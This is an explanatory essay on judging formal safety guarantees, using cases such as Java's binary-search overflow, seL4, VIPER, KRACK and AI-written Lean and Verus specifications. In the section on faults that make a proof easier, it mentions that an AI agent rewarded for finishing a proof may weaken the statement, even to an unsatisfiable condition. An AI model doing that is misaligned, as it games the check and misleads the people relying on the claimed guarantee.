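# How to tell sound formal safety guarantees from pseudo-rigorous ones

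## What a formal guarantee is made of

A formal guarantee is a claim about a system that rests on a mathematical proof. Engineers make such claims mostly about software, where the practice is called formal verification, but cryptographers and machine-learning researchers make them too. A proof covers every run that the stated requirements allow, whereas a test only shows how a program behaved on the inputs somebody tried. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, lists some places where people already depend on formal verification, including the software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro and the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of the control software found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed.

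A formal guarantee has several parts, and one can be wrong while the others are right. Even a very short program can show this.

### Binary search and its proof

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The program checks the middle element. If that element is too small, the value can only be in the upper half; if it is too large, only in the lower half. The program drops the other half and repeats the search on the one that remains.

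Binary search is easy to describe and surprisingly hard to write correctly. Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. About 90% of them still had bugs in their code after thirty minutes of testing and fixing, according to *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026). Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*, which made the example famous, includes a proof that its version is correct.

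Such a proof needs a *specification*, the precise statement of the property to prove. Let a be the list (an "array", with positions numbered from 0), key the value to find, and r the number that the program returns. The specification then has two halves:

- Precondition: a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i < j.
- Postcondition: if r ≥ 0, then a[r] = key; if r < 0, then no position in the array holds key.

The documentation for Java's standard library states the same guarantee in words: the result is non-negative exactly when the key is present. This guarantee appears in a bug report on file at OpenJDK (2003), the project behind the library.

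The *theorem* is that, for every key and every array that meets the precondition, the program stops and its result meets the postcondition. The precondition is an *assumption*, so the theorem does not apply to unsorted arrays.

The *proof* goes as follows. The program stores two positions, low and high, which mark the stretch where the key may still be. Everything below low is always smaller than the key, and everything above high is always larger. This is true at the start because nothing lies outside the stretch. Each pass computes a midpoint, mid. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, and the program can safely move low to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger, so is everything after it, and the program can safely move high to mid − 1. If the two are equal, the program returns mid. Since mid always lies between low and high, each pass either returns or removes at least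 one element from the stretch, so the search must end. If low passes high, the stretch is empty and the key is not in the array.

A person can check an argument of this length. For longer ones, people use a *proof checker*, or kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. The kernel of one such system, HOL Light, is only about 400 lines of code (Hales 2014, *Developments in Formal Proofs*). Even so, its results depend on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. These are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved.

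The remaining part is the *model*, the mathematical description of the system that the proof is about. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines formal verification as proving or disproving properties of "a computer system or its formal model". Murray and van Oorschot (2018) take a stricter view in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs. They hold that a proof applies only to the model, and that whether the real system behaves like the model is a separate question. Binary search is a good example in support of the stricter view.

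### The sum that was too large

Joshua Bloch wrote the binary search in Java's library. It computed the midpoint in the obvious way:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

A Java `int` has 32 bits, and its largest value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that, the machine in effect subtracts 2^32, and the result is negative. Halving the result leaves it negative, so the program tries to read an array element at a position below zero and crashes. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the fault had been in the library for about nine years and that the program Bentley had proved correct also contained it.

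A bug report at OpenJDK (2004) makes it possible to follow the failure number by number. The person who filed it created an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except for a 1 in the last position, and searched for the 1. The upper limit, high, stays at 1,099,999,999 throughout, and low climbs towards it:

| Pass | low | low + high | mid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
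| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

The last number matches the position in the error message quoted in the report. The library version in the report halved the sum by shifting its bits, which rounds down. The overflow can occur once an array has more than 2^30 elements, about 1.07 billion. One of Bloch's repairs is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the same number in ordinary arithmetic and never produces an intermediate value larger than high.

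The guarantee failed for Java because its model treats low and high as mathematical integers with no upper limit. The specification correctly describes what people want from a search, and the proof is also correct. Its one arithmetical step is that the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, lies between them, which is true. Paulson (2017) gives this simplification, exact arithmetic in place of finite-precision arithmetic, as an example of what a formal description may leave out, and warns that proofs about an unrealistic model will miss some failures.

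The same line is harmless in Python, whose integers grow as large as memory allows. Dasdan found it in Python's own library as of version 3.13. The same theorem and proof can therefore support a good guarantee in one language and a broken one in another, and a reader can't tell the difference from the proof alone.

Automated tools do not remove the problem by themselves. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, uses unlimited integers by default. It rejected the faulty midpoint in Dasdan's experiments because Dasdan had added an assertion that the sum must fit in 32 bits. Gobra, a verifier for the Go language, does not check for overflow by default, according to the *Overflow Checking* page of the Viper Project's manual. With the check switched on, Gobra reports an error at the midpoint line, and the repaired line passes. A program described as "verified with Gobra" has therefore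 been checked for overflow only if that command-line option was on.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too. That is sound advice, but this case supports it only weakly. Bentley did test the program, and a test would have exposed the fault only on an array of more than a billion elements, which, as Bloch notes, was inconceivable in the 1980s. Someone could have found the fault without running anything by checking what definition of an integer the proof used.

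### Kinds of guarantee

Program correctness is the oldest use of these ideas in software, but the same parts recur wherever people claim a proof about a system. The main kinds are these:

- A program-correctness proof shows that code meets its specification on every permitted input.
- A cryptographic security proof typically shows that any attacker with certain stated powers who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable.
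- A robustness certificate for a neural network shows that, for a given input, no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer.
- A privacy bound, such as differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.
- Proposed guarantees for AI systems would show that a system's actions, within a mathematical model of the world, keep the probability of some defined harm below a chosen limit.

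Guarantees further down this list depend more on the model. Java integers have an exact public definition, which a careful reader can compare with the one used in a proof. Nobody has a comparable definition of an attacker's abilities, let alone of the world in which an AI system acts.

### Sound, narrow and overclaimed

A *sound guarantee* meets three conditions:

- Somebody has proved the theorem.
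- The assumptions, including those built into the model, hold for the deployed system.
- The public claim has the same content as the theorem.

The old binary search in Java met the condition on proof but failed the condition on assumptions. Java's maintainers fixed it by changing the midpoint line. They could instead have kept the code and limited the guarantee to arrays of at most 2^30 elements. That narrower guarantee would have been sound, because the sum in the original line never overflows for arrays of that size.

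Recent practice divides the work similarly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. AI agents wrote much of the proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Lean checked it, so nobody has to trust the agents. Human reviewers must still judge whether the specification is right, whether the properties are the right ones for this code, and which trust assumptions they rest on. A machine can check whether the proof holds, but not whether the assumptions are true of the deployed system or whether the public claim fits the theorem.

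A claim is *pseudo-rigorous* when it looks like a proof (symbols, theorems, tool output) but doesn't establish what its makers advertise. The term should describe the claim rather than the mathematics behind it, because the same theorem can support an honest claim in one place and a pseudo-rigorous one in another. It helps to separate three grades.

An honest guarantee can be narrow. Ho and colleagues prove that the code computes the right results and does not crash, but they state that they do not prove it free of side channels, which leak secret data through, for instance, the time a computation takes. Bentley was similarly honest more than twenty years before Bloch's post. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, quotes his published remark that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", with "word overflow" among the open points. A narrow guarantee is also useful because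 it lets reviewers skip what has been proved. Murray and van Oorschot quote an explanation of the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, that describes the achievement as taking 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaving people to examine the rest.

A guarantee is overclaimed when the public claim goes further than the true theorem behind it. This has also happened to seL4, through no fault of its developers. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though a widely visible FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. The count is crude, since it would also include pages denying that seL4 is unhackable. But the confusion is understandable. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem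 well enough to teach it, and few people who repeat a headline will put in that much work.

Privacy products can be oversold in the same way. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its differential-privacy software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy adds random noise, and the strength of the protection depends on the amount of noise. A bound of that kind can't support the word "impossible". NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such promises.

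The worst grade has no theorem. Suppose a company runs its search program on a million arrays, sees no failure, and announces "mathematically assured search". The tests may be good evidence, but they cover only a sample of the possible inputs. No one has proved a precise statement, so a reviewer has no assumptions to check and no proof to read.

### Four warning signs

A *warning sign* is a feature that is more common in unsound claims than in sound ones. It is a reason to check a claim, but it does not prove the claim unsound. The Java program crashed even though Bentley's proof had none of the four signs below in any obvious form.

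A *specification gap* is a difference between the specification and what people want from the system. Suppose the specification of binary search required only that if the result r ≥ 0, then a[r] = key. A program that always returns −1 would satisfy it, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. Such a gap affects how well the theorem matches the public claim.

*Unexplained constants* mainly concern the assumptions. Anyone can derive the figure 2^30 in the binary search story, starting from the width of a Java integer. But if a vendor claimed, without a derivation or measurement, that its search fails at most once in 10^9 runs, the number would itself be an assumption about the deployed system, and nobody could tell whether it was true.

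Some *definitions cannot fail*. If "correct" means "returns the value that the code computes", every program is correct, even one that crashes. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, but it doesn't match the public claim, because customers take "correct" to rule something out. A precondition can also make a theorem empty. A theorem about sorted arrays of negative length holds for every program because no such arrays exist, so it fails the condition on assumptions.

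*Self-coined jargon* can affect two of the conditions. If a company calls its search "index-coherent" and never defines the term, there is no theorem to prove, so the condition on proof fails. If the term is defined but the definition is weaker than the phrase suggests, the theorem may still be good, but the public claim should be distrusted. Honest researchers also routinely coin terms ("differential privacy" was once new), so a reviewer has to look up the definition before drawing any conclusion from the name.

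## Find the theorem behind the announcement

Announcements of a proof usually leave out most of the theorem. The first step of a review is to put it back, by rewriting the announcement as one sentence of this form:

*For every input of kind A, under conditions B, system C has property D.*

A true statement about the old binary search in Java's library is that, under Java's rules for 32-bit integers, for every key and every sorted array of at most 2^30 elements, it stops and returns the key's position, or a negative number if the key is absent. The wording of such a statement should come from the theorem, in the paper or the proof files, because abstracts and press releases tend to omit the conditions.

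The reviewer then lists everything the announcement says or suggests beyond what the theorem states. Customers may believe these claims, but nobody has proved them. After that, the reviewer considers separately whether the stated property is the right one to want.

### The 123 verified libraries

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published proofs about open-source software. Anthropic's model Claude had written the proofs. Smith (2026) reported on them for DevOps.com in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, whose headline ends "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". A reader could easily conclude from that headline that the 123 libraries have no bugs left.

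The theorem is about something smaller, namely fuzz tests. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. A library does not run by itself, so its developers write small test programs, or entry points, which take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source code. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, about two per library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the method turns existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the other terms. Put together, they make this sentence:

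*For every input under 64 MB, on a RISC-V processor and a Linux system that behave as the proof's models describe, each of the 239 compiled test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

RISC-V is an open processor design. A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it should not touch, and an assertion is a check that programmers write into their code.

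This is a strong result. There are more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs under 64 MB, while a fuzzer that ran a million tests a second for a century would try about 3 × 10^15 of them. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. But the headline still goes well beyond the theorem:

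- **Other functions.** The theorem does not cover any part of a library that the test programs never call.
- **Other processors.** Compilers produce different machine code for each type of processor, and the proofs are about the RISC-V code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 design is much more widely used in practice.
- **Correct results.** An image library that turned every picture into a black rectangle would satisfy the theorem, as long as it did so without crashing or failing an assertion.
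- **Large inputs.** Nobody has proved anything here about a file of 64 MB or more.
- **Old releases.** If a test program crashes on some small input, the theorem is false for that version of the library. Where Claude found such a bug, the proof can only be about the repaired code, and users who have not updated do not benefit from it.

The 180 million lines don't belong in the sentence either. A longer proof took more work or came from a prover that produces more verbose proofs, but it doesn't establish a stronger property.

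The same project also shows how much what "verified" means can vary. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel agrees with the published standard for that format. That theorem covers the correctness of the code's results, not just the absence of crashes.

Anthropic is not to blame for most of the overstatement. The title of its report, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), is a claim about feasibility. The summary refers to "security properties in the compiled code", and one chapter covers limitations. In the introduction, Anthropic is less careful. It calls for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs" and suggests that formal verification could provide this guarantee, which is much stronger than a no-crash theorem.

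Disclosing the terms counts in the authors' favour because it lets anyone state the theorem without guessing and try to refute it. A single 10 MB file that crashed one of the 239 programs would show that either the proof or the model is wrong. The phrase "verified libraries" is too vague to test this way. Disclosure makes the public claim match the theorem, which is one of the conditions for a sound guarantee, but it is not evidence that the proof is correct or that the model matches real machines.

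### When part of the sentence is missing

Sometimes a reviewer can fill in only part of the sentence. Leip, writing for the security firm Zellic, announces a machine-checked proof that the firm thinks is the first of its kind. The proof "covers the behavior of a Linux process" while it runs a certain kind of x86 program from start to finish. The announcement describes the system exactly, down to how the program is linked to its standard library, but leaves the property vague, since "covers the behavior" could mean anything from "does not crash" to "computes the right answer". Zellic has published its work, so the reviewer can look for the property there.

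In other cases there is no theorem to look up. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Claude Opus 5.5 translate the code of a software kit into Lean and other formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing faults. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that some readers concluded verification now took only a prompt. They object that a run like this can find bugs very effectively and still leave open whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest here, but their objection is right. No one announced a property that holds for every input, so there is no theorem to state, and a reviewer should give Cherny's result the weight of good testing.

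When a part is missing, the reviewer should ask the makers for the exact statement and the name of the file that contains it. If they don't supply it, it is safest to give each missing part the weakest reading that the published text allows. If the announcement names no conditions, the reviewer should assume that some exist and that they may fail in practice. If it names no property, the reviewer should record that there is no known theorem, not that the system is unsafe, since the makers may have good tests or even an unpublished proof.

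### Lean code that proves something else

A correct, machine-checked theorem may also fail to prove the headline it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and roughly 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that in about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

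Paper 194 is one of them. Its stated main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. In the form used above, the theorem has almost no conditions. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement in its own right.

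OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved their main theorems, and the post suggests that some of the formalisations were unfinished at release. Readers overclaim when they take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked this paper". They can avoid this mistake by comparing the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper. Whether the two match is the first of four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about such code.

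A mismatch means that the main theorem depends on its written proof, as most of mathematics does. That is no reason to think the theorem is false, but written proofs do go wrong. Three of the 722 papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

In 1990 and 1991, a gap between what had been proved about the VIPER processor and what its advertising claimed led to threats of legal action and questions in the British Parliament. John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) in the 1980s at the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. They kept it simple so that people could prove things about it. It has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stops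 when it detects an error.

The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the registers and memory. The major-state level splits the execution of each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block level describes the main parts of the processor, and the gate level is the circuit design. A full proof would show that the gates do what the top level specifies.

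Advertisers wrote as if this proof existed. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes a December 1987 brochure in which Charter Technologies, the firm that marketed VIPER, promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its formal specification. A consultancy's 1988 article was more specific, saying that the "gate-level logic design has been proven to conform". The claim is that, for every instruction and every state of the registers and memory, the VIPER circuit makes the change that the top level prescribes.

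Avra Cohn was in a position to know, because RSRE had hired her group at the University of Cambridge to do the machine-checked proofs. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, later reviewed all the work for NASA. The two accounts agree on what the project had achieved:

| Levels compared | Method | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
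| Top and major-state | Machine-checked proof | Complete, but independent of how the arithmetic unit works |
| Top and block | Machine-checked analysis | Final comparison never made |
| Block and gate | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

*A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor: the first level* (Cohn, 1987) presents the one complete proof. The theorem covers only the first level, as the easily overlooked subtitle indicates. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps. It also exposed mistakes in the major-state description. For example, the check for illegal instructions applied to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. This invalidated a proof that Cullyer had earlier worked out by hand.

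Even so, Cohn wrote that verification at this level "does not actually ensure very much". Both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would succeed even if the unit added incorrectly. The actual chips also did not contain the mistakes that the proof exposed. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents, so the proof had only an informal connection to the product.

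At the block level, Cohn worked out what every instruction does, assuming that nobody resets the processor and that the memory always responds in time. She did not finish comparing the results with the top level, partly because resources ran out and partly because nobody had yet developed the necessary theory of bit strings. When she began this stage, the chips already existed and companies were advertising them.

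Cohn's warning was mainly about the word "verified". She thought nobody should use it without naming the level of detail, the features left out and the working assumptions, and that it must "under no circumstances be allowed to confer a false sense of security". She wrote that one could call the gate-level claim false, and that such claims could have catastrophic results if people took them as assurances against design failure. She still praised the designers for attempting verification. Brock and Hunt also admired the effort, but concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified".

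The warnings reached customers slowly. In July 1990 Computer Weekly reported that VIPER's first commercial user, Teknis International Railroad Systems of Adelaide, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation (full article passed on by Windley, 1990, in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*). Teknis had spent 18 months building a control system for railway signals and crossings around the chip. Cohn's report had gone to RSRE in May 1988, but Charter said it had not seen her findings until mid-1989. The Ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

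On 23 May 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle refused further comment on VIPER "in view of current legal proceedings", without naming the parties. Charter was in liquidation by late June. In April 1988 the Ministry had expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988), but Carlisle said in 1991 that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control used the chip.

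Carlisle also defended the design, describing a debate "among theoreticians" about the meaning of proof and saying that no one had found an error in VIPER. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, also saw a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means, and a generous reader might accept an exhaustive simulation as a proof. But RSRE had never shown that its simulation was exhaustive, and it had tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only in slices of 4 bits, so the gate-level claim fails even on that reading. The chip may well have been better than its competitors, but nobody had proved the theorem its buyers had paid for.

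### Naming the property

Alperen Keles makes a proposal close to Cohn's in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and say which properties of which system they have verified.

Keles accepts that experts once understood the shorthand. When researchers called seL4 or the C compiler CompCert "verified", readers assumed that the property was worth proving, because the work was hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Keles points out that readers also had better evidence than reputation, since other experts reviewed these systems, built on them and found bugs in them. AI has now made proofs much easier to produce. Keles guesses that it has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine, though the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.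 If anyone can get a machine-checked proof of a trivial property in an afternoon, readers can no longer infer from a proof that somebody thought the property important.

The second part of the proposal is that every discussion of formal verification should list what has been proved, what has not, and what one has to trust. Such lists have drawbacks. Even an expert may need days for a single theorem, as Pierce did with seL4's. Most people who rely on software can't study the lists, and a short label lets them use the judgement of somebody who has. Lists also get lost, as happened with seL4's FAQ. And a long list can hide what matters. "We did not examine the arithmetic unit" should have stopped a railway company from relying on the proof, but a reader could miss it among caveats like "We assume that the hardware works", which appears in almost every honest list. Authors can reduce this problem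 by putting the most serious omission first.

A headline has room to name the property and the system. EconoTimes ran the headline "No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points", which is only a few words longer than "123 verified libraries" and gives readers a fair idea of the theorem. The theorem's conditions will rarely fit in a headline, so someone with the right training still has to read them for everyone else.

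## Check that the specification says what people want

After finding the exact theorem, a reviewer still has to ask whether the property it establishes is worth having. A proof checker can't help with this, as the example of the search program that always returns −1 showed.

### A sorting program that loses everything

Suppose a vendor advertises a verified sorting program. The theorem is that, for every list of numbers, the program stops and its output is in order:

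- out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A specification for a sorting program might require only that no two elements of the output are out of order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two elements. The theorem is true and its proof takes one line, but a bank that sorted its payments with this program would lose all of them.

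An obvious repair is to require that the output be as long as the input. A row of zeros then passes. The reviewer can carry on in this way, adding a clause and looking for the worst program that still gets through:

| Clause added | Worst program that still passes | Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | [] |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
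| Every output value occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest value | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Every input value occurs in the output | Keep one copy of each value, then fill up with the smallest | [1, 1, 2, 3] |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | Only the correct answer passes | [1, 2, 3, 3] |

The last clause makes the three before it unnecessary. The complete specification is that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, with the same counts. Only the correct output can meet it, because the counts determine which numbers appear and the order determines where they go.

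This exercise works because people read specifications charitably. When they see the name "sort", they supply the missing clause without noticing, but they use only what is written when they are trying to cheat. Good candidates for the worst program are one that returns a constant, one that returns its input unchanged and one that never stops.

Some bad programs meet even the complete specification. One tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. At a billion arrangements a second, sorting 20 numbers could take 77 years. If the list holds customer records but the clause counts only the customers' ages, a program can attach the ages to the wrong names and still meet the specification. Whether such gaps matter depends on what people use the program for.

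Specifications of small functions often need more clauses than one expects. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, describe their work on PikeOS, an operating-system kernel used in aircraft. One of their examples is a function that returns the smallest element of an array. Its specification requires that the result be no larger than any element and that it be one of the elements. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning the lowest number the machine can store. The researchers concluded that for large systems the bottleneck had moved from verification to specification.

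### Faults that make a proof easier

A specification can also be too strict, or cover the wrong inputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a binary search that must return the first position of the key, or −1 if the key is absent. Each of their four faulty specifications goes wrong differently:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
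| Precondition too narrow | Excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] because a value repeats | Easier, but says nothing about arrays with repeats |
| Precondition too wide | Admits the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] | Harder: a correct search fails |
| Postcondition too weak | Accepts position 3 for the key 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Easier, but wrong answers pass |
| Postcondition too strict | Rejects −1 when the key is absent | Harder: a correct search fails |

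Whether a clause is faulty depends on what people want. The earlier specification for Java's search accepts any matching position, which is fine for Java but wrong for this task.

People usually notice a fault in the specification that makes the proof harder, because a correct program fails to verify. A precondition that is too narrow or a postcondition that is too weak doesn't stop a correct program from verifying, so it is easier to miss. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, in the extreme case by adding a condition that nothing can satisfy. An engineer with a deadline has a similar incentive.

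### The Wi-Fi attack that left the proof true

Under WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard also known as 802.11i, a device joining a network first exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key. An encryption protocol then uses the key to protect the data.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a separate proof for each section of the protocol. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), they showed that, under certain assumptions, the handshake produces a strong key that stays secret even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

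The encryption protocol turns the key and the packet number into a stream of random-looking bits, and combines that stream with the message. The packet number comes from a counter, which starts at zero when the device installs the key and goes up by one with each packet. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced a way to make the counter start again. Their key reinstallation attack, KRACK, goes as follows:

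1. The access point sends message 3 of the handshake. The device installs the key, sets its counter to zero and replies with message 4.
2. The attacker blocks message 4. The device, which considers the handshake finished, begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero.
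5. The next packets repeat earlier packet numbers under the same key, and so repeat the same streams of bits.

Let p and q be two messages that the device encrypts with the same stream s. The attacker sees p ⊕ s and q ⊕ s, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. Adding these cancels s and leaves p ⊕ q. An attacker who knows or can guess p, perhaps because it is a standard web request, can then work out q.

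The attacker never learns the key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* notes that the attacks therefore don't violate the properties that researchers had proved, including that the negotiated key remains private. The failure was even worse on Android 6.0 and some Linux systems. Their software followed a remark in the standard and cleared the key from memory after installing it, so the second installation used an all-zero key. Anyone could decrypt that traffic, but the negotiated key was still secret because the device was no longer using it.

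People want WPA2 to stop strangers from reading their traffic. A secret key is necessary for this but not sufficient. The specification must also include the requirement that no device ever encrypts two packets with the same key and packet number. The encryption proofs assumed this, but the handshake proof did not establish it. Green thinks nobody had looked closely at encryption and the handshake together because the number of cases to consider grows so fast.

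Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed in *Release the Kraken* that the first official defence was not enough. They could still trigger reinstallation of the group key, which all devices on a network share, by combining handshake messages with messages from a power-saving mode. They recommended a formal model of the standard. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. It covers the handshake, the encryption and the power-saving mode together, and lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Within this model, the researchers proved that the patched protocol meets its claimed guarantees. The work took about twelve person-months, so a proof about the combined system was hard but feasible.

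### When AI writes the specification

AI models now write many specifications. Several studies have measured how often these are *faithful formalisations*, formal statements with the same meaning as the informal originals.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, took 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. An agent built on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, translated them into Lean with the help of search tools and error messages from the compiler. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed. Two AI judges, who both had to give at least 9 points out of 10 for faithfulness, accepted only 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus quote slightly higher figures for the same study, 89.5% and 60.5%.)

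The judges were somewhat too harsh. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and by majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. An expert who checked 70 of the accepted translations confirmed 67. After correcting for both kinds of mistake, about 61% of all the translations were faithful, and roughly a quarter compiled but were wrong.

According to one textbook, a non-empty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation of this statement is false, even though it looks like a word-for-word copy, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The textbook statement implicitly assumes that the matrices have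 inverses. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points, so even a careful reader can miss such an error.

Showing the agent the compiler's error messages led to more good translations but also more bad ones. With no other tools, access to these messages raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203. The number that the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed with the judges rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with a statement that means something different from the original. Among runs with compiler feedback, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps produced a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Difficult statements also take more steps, so the editing may not be the only cause of this drop, but a translation that took many steps is worth rereading.

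Newer systems do much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which each had a single attempt and no tools. A further AI review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translator. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and Opus took part in reviewing its own work, so the true error rate could be higher. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports on a system that formalises whole research papers. Experts judged 473 of its 494 items (95.7%) faithful, but all of its output compiled, so compilation could not identify the other 21.

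Software specifications were harder for the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026. They gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They turned each specification into an ordinary program and ran it on inputs and outputs known to be right or wrong. Some of these came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models for 21.5% to 25.5%.

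Even when they could write correct code for a problem, the agents often wrote faulty specifications. These left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Even the best score is probably too high, since success rates kept falling as the researchers added tests. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of running them missed 26% of the failures. A specification may also reject a wrong output just because it excludes the valid input that goes with it. *VerusEval* (2026), a later benchmark, gives no credit for such rejections.

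In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to describe eleven existing systems in TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many simultaneous parts. Such a description has to match the code, because people use it to look for bugs there. In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the team reports asking Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping several servers in agreement. The answer passed the syntax checks and ran without trouble, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper.

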